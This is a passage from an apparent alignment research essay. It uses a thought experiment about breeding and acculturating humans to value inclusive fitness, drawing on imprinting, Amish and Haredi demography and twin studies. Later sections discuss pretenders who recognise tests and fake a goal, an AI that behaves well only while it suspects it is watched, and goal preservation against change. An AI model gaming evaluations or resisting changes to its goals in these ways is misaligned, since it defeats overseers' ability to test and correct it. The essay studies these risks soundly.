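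3. After this period the teaching signal stops for good, so the circuit keeps the settings it has.
4. The circuit's output runs along a fixed connection to the Steering Subsystem, which rewards the gosling for being near the object and for planning to get near it.

Genes would therefore need to specify only the crude detector, the timing and the connections, since the mother would already be in the gosling's surroundings. Byrnes thinks this is plausible but has not read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

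A reader noted that the gosling's understanding of the world keeps changing, so a frozen circuit might gradually stop recognising the mother. Byrnes agreed that this was possible and was sceptical of a direct fix, because after the early period the circuit has no independent check on whether it is right. A circuit that updated itself whenever its confidence reached 95 per cent might keep tracking the mother or end up responding to random patterns. A god would face the same risk with any goal it attached during the agent's childhood.

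Byrnes also suggests a cue from within the brain. Seeing someone else get punched in the stomach activates some of the same concepts as getting punched oneself, which produces a faint urge to cringe. Inborn circuits could treat this urge as a sign of another person's pain. But this method only works for states that have a particular feeling, and having high inclusive fitness doesn't have one.

### What a chick is born with and what it learns

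Imprinting is a good, well-studied example of what Barnett calls a slot. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) recounts how Konrad Lorenz's goslings followed his boots. But newly hatched birds do have preferences. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes experiments in which chicks without visual experience approached a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. By taking the stuffed bird apart, researchers traced the attraction to the head and neck, and later to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. The chicks also approached a stuffed duck and even a polecat.

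Chicks are also born with a preference for the way animals move. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) showed animations made only of points of light to chicks raised in the dark. The chicks preferred points that moved like an animal, even if the animal was a cat. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes another experiment, in which chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled images.

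These preferences direct the chick toward a broad class of things, and it then learns to recognise one of them. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, 15 minutes of looking at a conspicuous object is enough for a chick to learn a preference for it. McCabe also reports evidence that the inborn and learned preferences are separate. When experimenters destroyed a region of the forebrain, chicks lost their learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder but mostly kept their preference for the stuffed fowl.

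Ducklings can imprint even on an abstract relation. In an experiment McCabe describes, researchers showed ducklings an object with two halves that either matched or differed in shape or colour. They then gave the ducklings a choice between two new objects, one with matching halves and one without. The ducklings had learned "sameness" or "difference" and used it to choose. This is some evidence that Barnett's god could give an agent an abstract goal, although the ducklings could see the relation at a glance.

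### How the wrong object fills the slot

In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) compared an unnatural object with a natural one. They put day-old chicks in running wheels in front of either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed jungle fowl. After three 40-minute sessions, they measured how much of each chick's running was toward the familiar object. At first, chicks trained on the box preferred it more strongly than the other chicks preferred the fowl. By the next day, the difference had disappeared.

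The experimenters then showed some of the chicks the other object for 40 minutes and tested them again a day later. Chicks that had seen the fowl first still did 67 per cent of their running toward it. Those that had seen the box first did 48 per cent of theirs toward the box, which amounts to no preference. Cherepov and colleagues think an inborn attraction to natural objects was overtaking the learned attachment. So a chick can become attached to a wrong object within an hour or two, but that attachment is less lasting than one to an object that suits its inborn preferences.

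Later experience can also change the attachment. McCabe describes chicks that imprinted on a green or blue ball and came to prefer a ball of the other colour after long exposure to it. When experimenters then isolated such chicks for three days, the first preference returned. The object a designer presents first therefore has an advantage, but a later one can displace it for a time.

Parents can make similar mistakes. A hen that raises ducklings after someone swaps her eggs probably treats whatever hatches under her as her own, a rule that works in almost any nest. According to *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds*, hens treat adopted chicks differently from their own only at the very start. Ewes are harder to fool, because they learn their own lamb's smell just after giving birth and refuse to look after others. Hens and ewes both become attached to particular young animals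 without needing any idea of genes.

The biology supports a limited form of Barnett's idea. Inborn mechanisms can attach strong value to something an animal has to learn about, as long as a simple cue usually identifies the right thing. The value may well be terminal, since a chick becomes attached to an object just by seeing it, without needing food as a reward.

### Barnett's slot for fitness

Barnett's fourth proposal is to breed people with such a slot for inclusive fitness. His main example of an existing slot is gender. A baby doesn't know what sex or gender is, but it learns, and later often feels attracted to a specific gender. He notes that this is not fully reliable, because people's sexual interests are not confined to one gender.

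His other example is the beliefs of one's own group. People readily learn what their community believes, and this changes how they behave. He thinks Barnett's proposal to use culture to make "maximise inclusive fitness" one of these beliefs fails, because many other beliefs could take its place and because people also care about things besides their group's beliefs.

Barnett supposes that humans evolved to learn about gender and group culture easily because both were conspicuous and mattered for reproduction. The god should therefore make inclusive fitness equally conspicuous and useful. In the society he imagines, everybody talks fanatically about fitness and tries to maximise it, and people are extremely attracted to those who understand it and are devoted to it. Nobody would want to live like this at first, so the god may have to threaten people. It would have to control the first few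 generations especially closely to make sure adults indoctrinated their children. People who were quick to learn about fitness and act on it would then find more partners and leave more descendants.

At 25 years per generation, Barnett's guess of tens to thousands of generations would take from a few centuries to tens of thousands of years. Experiments with insects suggest that selection can improve learning in a number of generations near the low end of his guess. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* describes parasitic wasps trained by laying eggs in hosts on a yellow or blue background. Researchers bred only from females that later chose the colour they had been trained on, and the wasps' learning improved significantly within ten generations. However, *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that similar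 selection on flies trained with odours produced no lasting improvement in about ten generations.

There is also some evidence that selection can favour learning one particular thing, as Barnett's proposal requires. *Origins of Knowledge* describes work by Dunlap and Stephens, who paired a nasty taste with either colour or odour for dozens of generations of fruit flies. The results support the idea that a species evolves to learn the associations that were reliable in its past. But the flies could already detect colours and odours, and selection only changed how readily they learned what these signified. Breeding people to learn about inclusive fitness would be much harder, and the god would still have to make them value it.

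### Why fitness has no simple cue

A slot for a mother can use a face or a way of moving, and a slot for gender can use bodies and voices, which surround every child. Inclusive fitness has no appearance, sound or smell. An aunt can't see whether her niece would have survived without her, which decides whether the niece counts toward the aunt's inclusive fitness. Much of inclusive fitness also depends on births decades after childhood, far too late to guide a teaching signal like the one in Byrnes's sketch.

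Some parts of the sum have cues, such as familiarity for close relatives. A slot that uses these cues would produce love for particular people, including any adopted siblings. Turner similarly notes that people reliably come to value dogs, food and family, but not inclusive genetic fitness "in its abstract form".

The god could try to create a cue. Suppose teachers ring a particular bell whenever they talk about inclusive fitness, and the god breeds people to value whatever idea they learn with the bell. Genes would then have to specify only a detector for the sound. But a child would also hear the teacher's voice and praise for right answers along with the bell, and might come to value those. A child too young to understand relatedness might come to value having lots of babies instead. And if a later teacher rang the bell during lessons about another subject, children would value that subject,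 much as Lorenz's goslings followed his boots.

A designer who could find the finished concept in the brain would not need a cue. AI developers avoid part of the order problem because language models learn many human concepts from text before developers train them toward a goal.

### Why Barnett still expects imitation

Barnett thinks his society might well produce a slot for fitness, given enough time and effort. But people there would also gain status and sex, which they already want, by appearing devoted to fitness. Someone could learn the concept, talk about it constantly and have a large family only for these rewards. Barnett expects such people to abandon fitness if they get the chance.

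Like the people who merely disliked contraception, these imitators would survive selection as long as they left as many descendants as the truly devoted, and they would have a head start because people already want approval. Raising the rewards for devotion to fitness would not solve this. Selection would favour people who learn about it easily faster, but everyone else would have more reason to imitate them.

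The devoted might gain an advantage if others could spot insincerity. But many of their rivals would be sincere too. They would value fitness because their community did, and would just as sincerely adopt a different creed in a community that held one.

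## Teaching the goal through upbringing and culture

Barnett's second proposal relies on how quickly a community can teach a child a creed. This can happen before the child is ten, while breeding people to value fitness might take thousands of years. The god sets up a culture in which everybody knows genetics, and adults teach children from an early age that the most important thing in life is how many children they go on to have, or even their inclusive fitness itself. The adults might give a religious reason. Children learn to calculate what fraction of their genes they share with other people, and adults train them to care about people in proportion to that fraction.

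Barnett expects some people in this culture to care about fitness for its own sake and others to go along for social reasons. He also expects the creed to change once the god stops intervening. No known community has taught inclusive fitness as a creed, but several have taught their members for generations to have large families, and demographers have recorded the results.

### How approval might turn into a goal

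A small child has no interest in genes, but she wants her mother's approval and dislikes punishment. Suppose she has ten sweets to divide between her brother and her cousin. Her mother praises her for giving eight to her brother and two to her cousin, and scolds her for giving them five each, because a brother shares half her genes and a cousin an eighth. The child soon learns to divide the sweets eight and two, but only to please her mother.

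As she gets older, more people praise her for such choices and give her reasons for them. Teachers explain relatedness, priests tell her that God made people to pass on their genes, and the women she most admires have ten children. She comes to believe that a good person puts fitness first, and she wants to be a good person. The god hopes that by adulthood she will want many descendants even when nobody is watching. She will then teach her own children, and the god will no longer have to do anything.

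People sometimes come to value things they first did for approval. A boy who practises the piano to please his father may still play at forty, alone in the house, though other boys with equally keen fathers stop as soon as they leave home.

The method works only because people already care about approval and punishment. That gives them a reason to act as if they have the chosen goal even if they don't, as in the society Barnett designs to breed a slot for fitness. He worries that people would "Goodhart" on approval, meaning they would pursue the measure of success that others reward and neglect what it was supposed to measure.

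He also points out that we know culture can shape human values only because we are human and have seen it happen. A designer working with an unfamiliar kind of agent might not know whether that agent cared about approval.

### Three communities that prize large families

The Amish are a Christian group in North America. Their upbringing resembles the one Barnett imagines, with God's command in place of genetics. *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson, 2025) describes how sermons and everyday contact teach young adults that they should marry and have many children. The Amish take the Bible's "Be fruitful and multiply" literally. Couples gain prestige by marrying and having a first child, and single people and childless couples have no equivalent way to gain it. To become a church leader, a man must also have an orderly family,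 which in practice means a wife and several children.

Religious communities can withhold approval too. *The Association between Religiosity and Fertility Intentions Via Grandparenting* cites the researcher McQuillan's account of how ceremonies for births and marriages let a church see who is following its teaching. If the church refuses someone these rites, that person can no longer take a full part in the community.

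Amish families have stayed large. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) estimated the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if birth rates at each age stayed the same throughout her life. The paper used a government survey and, separately, 71 household directories that Amish communities compiled. Both gave just over six children for the years since 2000, and an earlier study found about six for Amish women born in the 1950s. The rate for the whole United States fell from slightly over 2 in 2007 to around 1.66. The paper found modest signs of birth control in the less strict Amish groups, but none in the strictest.

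Most Amish children also join the church as young adults. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the share at 85 per cent or more. It estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in June 2026 and that their number doubles about every 20 years. Nearly all of this growth comes from births. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that he and his colleagues had found only 154 people who joined from outside over the past 70 or 80 years. He added that even fewer members seem to have left recently.

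The Hutterites, who live in colonies and share their possessions, have changed much more. According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, Hutterite women averaged more than ten births until the mid-twentieth century. The number began to fall in the 1960s and reached 4.8 by 1990. Retention was 98 per cent into the 1970s and is now lower, perhaps about the same as the Amish rate.

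Hutterites oppose birth control, and *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* notes that they followed this rule unusually strictly until at least the second half of the century. The decline in fertility seems to have come partly from later marriage and partly from married couples having fewer children. *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population* followed women in one branch and found that birth rates within marriage rose up to the cohort born in 1926–1930 and fell in later cohorts, particularly at ages 30 to 39. One would expect this pattern if couples had begun to stop having children once they had enough. Steven Nolt, who directed the recent census, suggests that housing may also matter, because colonies follow a fairly standard plan and a family can't simply add a room.

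The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are somewhere between the Amish and the Hutterites. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, report that Haredi women in Israel had 7.5 children each in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023, compared with 2.2 for other Jewish women. The Haredi population grew from 750,000 in 2009 to about 1.45 million in 2025. Ynetnews' *Israel's high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn* gives a lower estimate of 6.2 children, based on birth records, and says that fertility fell less than expected after the government cut child allowances in the early 2000s, even though far more Haredi women took jobs. This is some evidence that the wish for a large family can survive when large families become more expensive. But Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025)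 projects a fall to 4.3 children, apparently by the end of the 2030s.

Estimates of how many Haredim leave are fairly close. Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* reports that Out for Change, an organisation that helps people who leave, analysed official surveys. Of Israelis who grew up in Haredi homes, 12.5 per cent of those born between 1997 and 2001 no longer call themselves Haredi, compared with 8.9 per cent of those born between 1982 and 1986. The Jerusalem Post's *Haredi population projections to be less than previous estimates* cites earlier research projecting that about 15 per cent of each generation would leave. Ynetnews' *Switching sides* reports a survey in which more than 90 per cent of those raised Haredi had stayed, but the survey covered only 591 Jewish adults, of whom probably a few dozen grew up Haredi.

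### What members of these communities value

An Amish couple with seven children may love children, want to obey God, want their neighbours' respect or need help on the farm. Most couples probably have several of these motives.

Comparisons between Amish groups don't separate the motives very well. *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* counts live births to women aged 45 and over. The average was 5.76 in the New Order, the most progressive group, and 10.42 among the Swartzentruber Amish, the most conservative. Stricter teaching may well explain much of this difference. But within the Old Order alone, farming families averaged 6.88 births and other families 5.90, presumably because children are useful on a farm.

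If people have children mainly for approval, it should matter who their neighbours are. Shetler and Anderson tested this among 5,706 Amish households in Holmes County. In the strict denominations, couples past childbearing age had more children if they lived near church leaders. In the lenient denominations, the same was true of couples who were still likely to have children. They found no evidence of the effect among older couples in lenient denominations or younger couples in strict ones. These results are weak evidence about motives, because couples partly choose where to live, and a devout neighbour may strengthen someone's sincere belief as easily as their wish to look good.

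It is clearer that these communities do not value inclusive fitness. Someone who valued it would have no reason to wait for marriage before having children, but only 0.4 per cent of births in the Amish directories were outside marriage. An Amish woman who never finds a husband will therefore almost always remain childless, even if this lowers her inclusive fitness. Many Haredi men also spend years in full-time religious study after they marry. Cahaner and Malach count 111,604 of them in 2023, and these men and their wives presumably see study as worthwhile in itself.

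The communities also depart from Hamilton's weights in how they treat relatives. A brother who leaves the church still shares half of one's genes, so a person devoted to inclusive fitness would help him as readily as a brother who stayed. Stone and colleagues note that most high-fertility religious groups to some degree shun or isolate relatives who leave, although Amish groups vary widely in how they do this. Raising a sister's children also doesn't count toward "Be fruitful and multiply," which makes no distinction between a niece and a stranger.

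Obedience to God could be a terminal goal, with having children partly a means to it. If church leaders came to read the verse as a blessing rather than a command, members who would have had large families out of obedience might have smaller ones and feel just as faithful.

These communities therefore have an easier task than Barnett's god. They teach a short command that a child can remember, and most people are fond of children anyway. The god would have to teach people to value a weighted sum and follow it even when it conflicts with love, marriage and faith.

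### How much parents pass on

Barnett says that even if the god could identify a true believer, it would have no reliable way to make sure the believer's children believed too. Twin studies give some idea of how much the home contributes. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up together. If fraternal twins are almost as similar as identical twins, their similarity probably comes mostly from the home. The simplest calculation is

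*share of differences due to genes = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)*

*share due to the shared home = 2 × fraternal twins' correlation − identical twins' correlation.*

Suppose that at age 15, religiousness correlates at 0.7 between identical twins and 0.6 between fraternal twins. Genes then account for 20% of the differences between people and the shared home for 50%. The rest comes from individual experience and measurement error. If the correlations at age 35 are 0.6 and 0.4, genes account for 40% and the shared home for only 20%. These numbers are invented, but twin studies of religiousness have generally found that the influence of genes grows and that of the shared home shrinks between adolescence and adulthood. Teenagers mostly go to church if their parents do, whereas adults can decide for themselves, so their own temperament matters more.

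Other traits show a similar pattern. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern to leave a legacy, says that the shared home usually has only a modest effect on adult traits and almost none on adult cognitive ability. It mentions exceptions, including some abnormal traits and perhaps attitudes. A belief that fitness matters most is an attitude, so the god might teach it somewhat more successfully than the usual pattern suggests.

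However, twin studies measure only what makes people within one population differ. If every home in a community taught the same creed, the creed could not make children from one home differ from children in another. The estimated effect of the home would therefore leave out the creed, even if every child believed it for life. Adoption studies, which compare adopted children with the unrelated parents who raised them, have the same limitation when all the parents teach the same thing. Twin studies are therefore better evidence about a couple trying to raise fitness maximisers in an ordinary town than about a god that controls the whole town.

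Amish family sizes also suggest that the community matters more than the particular parents. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a study of Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879. The correlation between the number of children a couple had and the number in the family each spouse grew up in was 0.09 for wives and 0.07 for husbands. The size of the family the wife grew up in explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in how many children couples had. These couples did not use birth control, so the differences between them probably came mostly from health, luck and age at marriage.

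The god would therefore need to control more than the parents, and might have to limit contact with outsiders. Tercatin reports that about 13 per cent of Israelis raised Haredi and born between 1957 and 1961 have left the community, compared with around 7.5 per cent of those born over roughly the next two decades. Adar Anisman, one of the researchers, attributes the drop to the community closing itself off in the 1970s, which made it harder to leave. The share who leave has since risen again. Internet use among Haredi adults also rose, from 28 per cent in 2008–2009 to 69 per cent recently, but the two increases may be unrelated.

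### What 85 per cent retention implies

A small loss in each generation adds up. Suppose 100 people found a community and marry only each other, every couple has two children, and 85 per cent of each generation keep the value they grew up with. If the descendants of those who lose it never regain it, the number who still hold it after five generations is

*100 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 44.*

Now suppose every couple has six children, as the Amish do. Each generation is three times as large as the last, and 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 times as many people hold the value. After five generations, about 10,800 people hold it. The Amish have grown at roughly this rate. Their population doubles every 20 years, so it becomes 2.55 times as large in about 27 years, a plausible length for an Amish generation.

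But the 100 founders now have 24,300 descendants, and 10,800 is still only 44 per cent of them. Large families have made the community grow without making parents any more likely to pass the value on to their children.

This assumes that people who leave also have six children per couple. If they and their descendants have two, as most of their neighbours do, the founders have only about 13,900 descendants, and 78 per cent of these hold the value. The percentage is higher because people who leave have fewer descendants. In every generation, 15 per cent of children in the community still lose the value, though the god might mistake the higher percentage for a sign of better teaching.

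| Retention per generation | Hold the value after five generations, equal family sizes | People holding it per 100 founders, six children per couple | Hold the value if leavers have two children per couple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 90% | 22,000 | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 14,300 | 85% |
| 85% | 44% | 10,800 | 78% |

A community with six children per couple grows as long as more than a third of its children stay, so its growth is poor evidence that it passes on its values well.

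Retention is unlikely to stay the same for five generations, and among the Haredim it has both risen and fallen within sixty years. It could improve without anyone planning it if the people who leave tend to be those whose temperament suits the community least, and if that temperament is heritable. There would then be selection for willingness to stay, which would favour people who like belonging, whether or not they care about the creed.

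Retention also measures membership, which is only a proxy for holding the value. Some people who leave keep much of what they learned. In the official surveys that Tercatin describes, two-thirds of former Haredim still call themselves religious or traditional-religious, and fewer than one in five are secular. People can also stay and change their minds together. Hutterite families began to shrink in the 1960s, when about 98 per cent of children still stayed in the colonies. At that rate, the calculation predicts that 90 per cent of descendants will hold the founders' values after five generations, but within about thirty years women were having fewer than half as many children.

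## Testing whether the goal is terminal and whether it lasts

A woman who grew up in the god's pro-fitness culture has eight children and sends part of her wages to a cousin's family. She may value inclusive fitness for its own sake, or she may want her neighbours' respect. As long as the neighbours admire large families, the god can't tell which by watching her.

Whether a goal is terminal or instrumental matters once circumstances change. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an AI that values only calculating the digits of pi and treats people well because doing so helps it calculate more digits. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would yield more digits, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". To learn which kind of goal it has instilled, the god must find a situation in which the two kinds lead to different actions.

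### Taking away the reward

Plato's *Republic* contains a very old version of the test for whether a goal is terminal. Glaucon says that people accept exercise, medical treatment and money-making only for their rewards, but want sight and health both for their own sake and for what they bring. He asks Socrates to ignore the rewards of justice and explain what justice by itself does for the soul. He then imagines a just man whom everybody believes to be unjust. If this man stays just, he can't be doing it for his reputation.

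Psychologists have used similar reasoning to study why people help each other. Batson and Shaw (1991) point out that seeing someone in need is distressing, so a person may help only to relieve their own distress. Even a soldier who dives on a grenade to save his comrades may be trying to escape the guilt he would otherwise feel.

In-Mind's *Altruism* describes a way to separate these motives. Experimenters let some potential helpers easily stop watching the other person suffer, without having to help. People who want only to end their own distress should help less when they can easily leave. People who want to end the other person's suffering should help just as much, because leaving doesn't relieve it. More than half a dozen experiments have used this design, and the results have mostly favoured altruism. But leaving doesn't necessarily get rid of guilt, so a different experiment is needed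 to test whether people help to avoid it.

### Moving believers to a hostile culture

In Barnett's proposed test, the god raises people in the pro-fitness culture and then moves them to an anti-fitness one. Those who had large families for approval should stop doing so, while the true believers would "(hopefully)" keep their values.

Several kinds of people could pass without valuing fitness, because the move takes away the neighbours' approval but leaves other motives in place. Someone who learned as a child that small families are shameful may still feel ashamed in a town that admires them. Someone who was taught a religious reason for having many children may expect God to reward her wherever she lives. A man who loves babies will go on having them, and a stubborn man may have more children to defy his new neighbours.

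A sincere believer could also fail this test. Barnett notes that people who spend a long time away from a cult may lose even deeply held beliefs. If the god checks after a month, it may be measuring habit, but if it waits twenty years, the hostile culture may have changed the person. People who leave the Amish or the Haredim go through a similar test naturally, but they are poor evidence because many of them presumably had doubts before they left.

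The god could also test for the other motives. For example, a woman could choose between having one more child and secretly paying for treatment that would give her infertile sister three. By Hamilton's weights, her own child counts as 1 and her sister's three children count as 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If both options are an equal burden to her, she will pay for the treatment if she is devoted to inclusive fitness and have the baby if a baby is what she wants. Because the payment is secret, she can't win approval by making it.

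### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose the god starts out 10 per cent confident that a person's goal is terminal. A person with the terminal goal always passes, while a pretender passes each test 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goal is terminal after n passes in a row is

*0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ).*

After ten passes, the probability that the goal is terminal is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.097), or about 51 per cent. If the pretender recognises every test and behaves accordingly, its chance of passing each one rises from 0.8 to 1, and the probability that the goal is terminal stays at 10 per cent however many tests the god runs.

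In a mixed case, one pretender in ten recognises every test and the rest pass 80 per cent of the time:

| Tests passed in a row | No pretender recognises tests | One pretender in ten recognises all tests | All pretenders recognise all tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 51% | 36% | 10% |
| 20 | 91% | 50% | 10% |
| 30 | 99% | 52% | 10% |

In the mixed case the figure can never rise above 53 per cent, because the tests eventually remove all the careless pretenders but none of the careful ones. A few careful pretenders therefore reduce the god's confidence more than many careless ones do.

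The other assumptions are also generous. If a sincere person passes each test only 95 per cent of the time, ten straight passes leave the god 38 per cent confident instead of 51. If the god starts out 1 per cent confident, which may be more realistic for such an unusual goal, ten passes raise its confidence to only about 9 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Someone who turned down contraceptives on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday, whatever the reason, so repeating the offer adds little evidence.

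One hard test can provide more evidence than many easy ones. If only one pretender in ten would pay for the sister's treatment, a single pass on that test raises the god's confidence from 10 to 53 per cent, slightly more than ten passes on the easier tests would.

### What a more capable tester could do

If a tester is powerful enough to watch people anywhere and arrange events that look like ordinary luck, fewer pretenders will recognise a test. A tester who also understands the recipient's mind can choose harder tests, because it can predict which situations pretenders will handle badly. Barnett's god has the power but lacks this understanding.

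The god can also travel back in time and rerun events. It could watch a woman decide whether to help her sister, return to the same morning, and change only whether the neighbours will find out. No human experimenter can compare a person with herself in this way. Rerunning the morning without changing anything would probably produce the same decision.

Some situations are hard to stage even with these powers. If people know that an omnipotent god exists, it can't convince them that nobody is watching, and they would suspect that even its real departure was another test. Bostrom mentions a similar possibility in a footnote, where a superintelligent agent thinks it may be living in a computer simulation and acts on its guesses about who is running it. If an agent that only pretends to have the chosen goal always suspects it is being watched, it will always behave well. That may be enough for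 some designers, but the good behaviour depends on the suspicion.

The god would also struggle to test what recipients would do if they could defeat it. They would doubt a false offer of such power, like the man told that he was God-Emperor of the galaxy. If the god made the offer real, it could no longer stop recipients who failed the test.

Testers can't stage a situation they haven't thought of. A tester in 1850 would not have offered anyone frozen embryos, and Barnett's god would likewise leave later inventions out of its tests.

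### Losing the goal through reflection

A person who passes every test honestly may still lose the goal later. Barnett imagines someone who thinks hard about ethics and finds no reason to care about fitness. He compares this person to hardcore utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's well-being and may realise on reflection that they don't value honour or loyalty for their own sake.

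Learning where a value came from can start this kind of reflection. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments reason the same way about values. They claim that natural selection shaped our values without tracking what is really valuable, and that our values are therefore unjustified.

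The god's humans could be more unsettled to learn that someone arranged their schooling and their ancestors' marriages to make them care about fitness. The effect would probably depend on how they hold the value. A woman who puts fitness first because she believes it is right has lost her grounds for that belief. If she simply loves the thought of having descendants, as people love sweets, there may be no belief to undermine. People keep eating sweets after they learn why humans evolved to like them. A goal that teachers instil by giving reasons may therefore be more vulnerable to reflection than an inborn taste.

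Some debunking arguments count against fitness in particular as a goal. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but leaves universal benevolence intact. Someone who accepted this might still care about others in general but stop caring especially about their own genes. Dale and Saad call debunking arguments extremely controversial, but they point out that an AI could change its values in response to an argument whether or not the argument is correct, and the same is surely true of people.

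### Keeping the word and changing the meaning

Barnett's second kind of change is harder to notice. Someone may think about what inclusive fitness means, reason that all living things have DNA and share a common ancestor, and end up caring about the total number of living things. They have not rejected the creed and may feel they have finally understood it.

The new goal is very different from the old one. Someone who wants as many living things as possible should spend their money on nutrient broth rather than on helping their nieces, because a litre of broth can hold about a trillion bacteria, over a hundred times the number of people on Earth.

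In everyday life, however, the two readings can agree for years, because raising children serves both. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism*, makes a similar point about moral systems, which mostly agree about familiar cases and diverge in extreme ones. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for a while, so it doesn't matter which one you board until they split and end up on opposite sides of the map.

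Some reinterpretation is unavoidable, so the god can't simply forbid it. A person who cares about her "blood" and then learns about genes has to decide what her old concern means in terms of genes. Bostrom notes that an agent may need to translate its goal when its picture of the world changes. The god would have to make sure that people translate the goal the way the god itself would.

### Why believers' children may not believe

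The goal can also end with the person who holds it, as the losses from communities that prize large families suggest.

An agent that truly holds a goal may still not want to pass it on unchanged. A mother who wants to maximise her own inclusive fitness values her children equally, so she wants her daughter to share food with a full brother whenever he gains more than the daughter loses. But if the daughter wants to maximise *her* own inclusive fitness, Hamilton's rule implies that she will share only when he gains more than twice what she loses. The biologist Robert Trivers described this as parent–offspring conflict in the 1970s. A fitness-maximising mother would therefore do best to raise children who are more generous to each other than fitness-maximisers would be.

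### Would the recipient protect its goal?

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a reason to expect a terminal goal to last once an agent has it. He imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation or an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against what it used to want, so an agent that foresees this has reason to protect its goal now. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and considers it, in a sense, even more fundamental than survival. If the argument applied to the god's humans, the god would have to succeed only once, because the humans would then guard the goal themselves.

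Reflection need not weaken such a goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) points out that an agent needs a criterion to decide whether one goal is better than another. If the agent values only fitness, it will presumably judge alternative goals by how well they serve fitness, and so keep fitness as its goal.

An agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Bostrom's examples include an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust its promises, and one that already wants to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another example, in which an agent adopts a real desire for revenge to deter attackers. In Häggström's example, an agent that wants paperclips is offered 10¹⁷ of them if it agrees to care about ecosystems instead. It may accept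 because this gets it more paperclips than refusing would. Häggström concludes that superintelligent agents would rarely or never change their final goals outside special strategic situations like this.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument for goal preservation. They claim that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it can do everything the goal currently requires until it gives the goal up, and after that it no longer needs to pursue it.

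A critic answered with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic thinks her decision not to press it is irrational, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that not pressing it will prevent her from getting one.

Participants in the online debate about *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* traced much of the disagreement to how an agent scores the future. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world at later times, V₀ the agent's present way of scoring them, and V₁, V₂ and so on the ways it will score them by then. The agent could maximise either

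*V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + … or V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …*

Suppose a woman expects twenty grandchildren if she keeps caring about reproductive fitness, and four if she comes to care only about gardening. If she judges by her present values, she will keep her goal because it leads to more grandchildren. If she judges each year by the values she will have then, she might gladly become a gardener, because a good garden is easier to get. One participant noted that agents that judge this way would want to switch immediately to very easy goals.

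Southan accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that agents might protect their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. His narrower claim does not imply that the god's humans will stop valuing fitness, but it suggests that valuing fitness for its own sake is not enough to make them keep that goal. They must also judge the future by what they value now, as Gandhi presumably would if someone proposed to make him willing to murder.

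### Why humans let their goals change

People often don't protect their goals in this way. Bostrom observes that we seem happy to let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. Sometimes we change them knowingly. A person who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake afterwards.

Human goals are also mixed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things have many inconsistent values and so must compromise, which makes them more robust because competing concerns limit extreme choices. The god, however, wants an extreme choice. If a man cares about fitness, music and a quiet life, his love of quiet gives him a reason to let his concern for fitness fade, and he has no single standard that requires him to resist.

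Someone who valued fitness above all else would have a stronger reason to protect that goal. But people who already value other things have the same reason to protect those values from the god. Even people who want to keep a goal can't make it permanent, though they can avoid certain books and choose like-minded friends.

### Is permanence a fair standard?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that we should judge designed agents by a standard that our own descendants would fail. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (September 2025), he reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By his summary, they argue that we can infer little from an AI's training about what it will want once circumstances change, that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us, and that we should therefore expect powerful AIs to kill us.

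Hanson objects that this argument "proves too much", because human descendants also change through selection and training. If we can't predict what they will want, and they will far outnumber us, the same reasoning implies that they will kill whoever is left of us.

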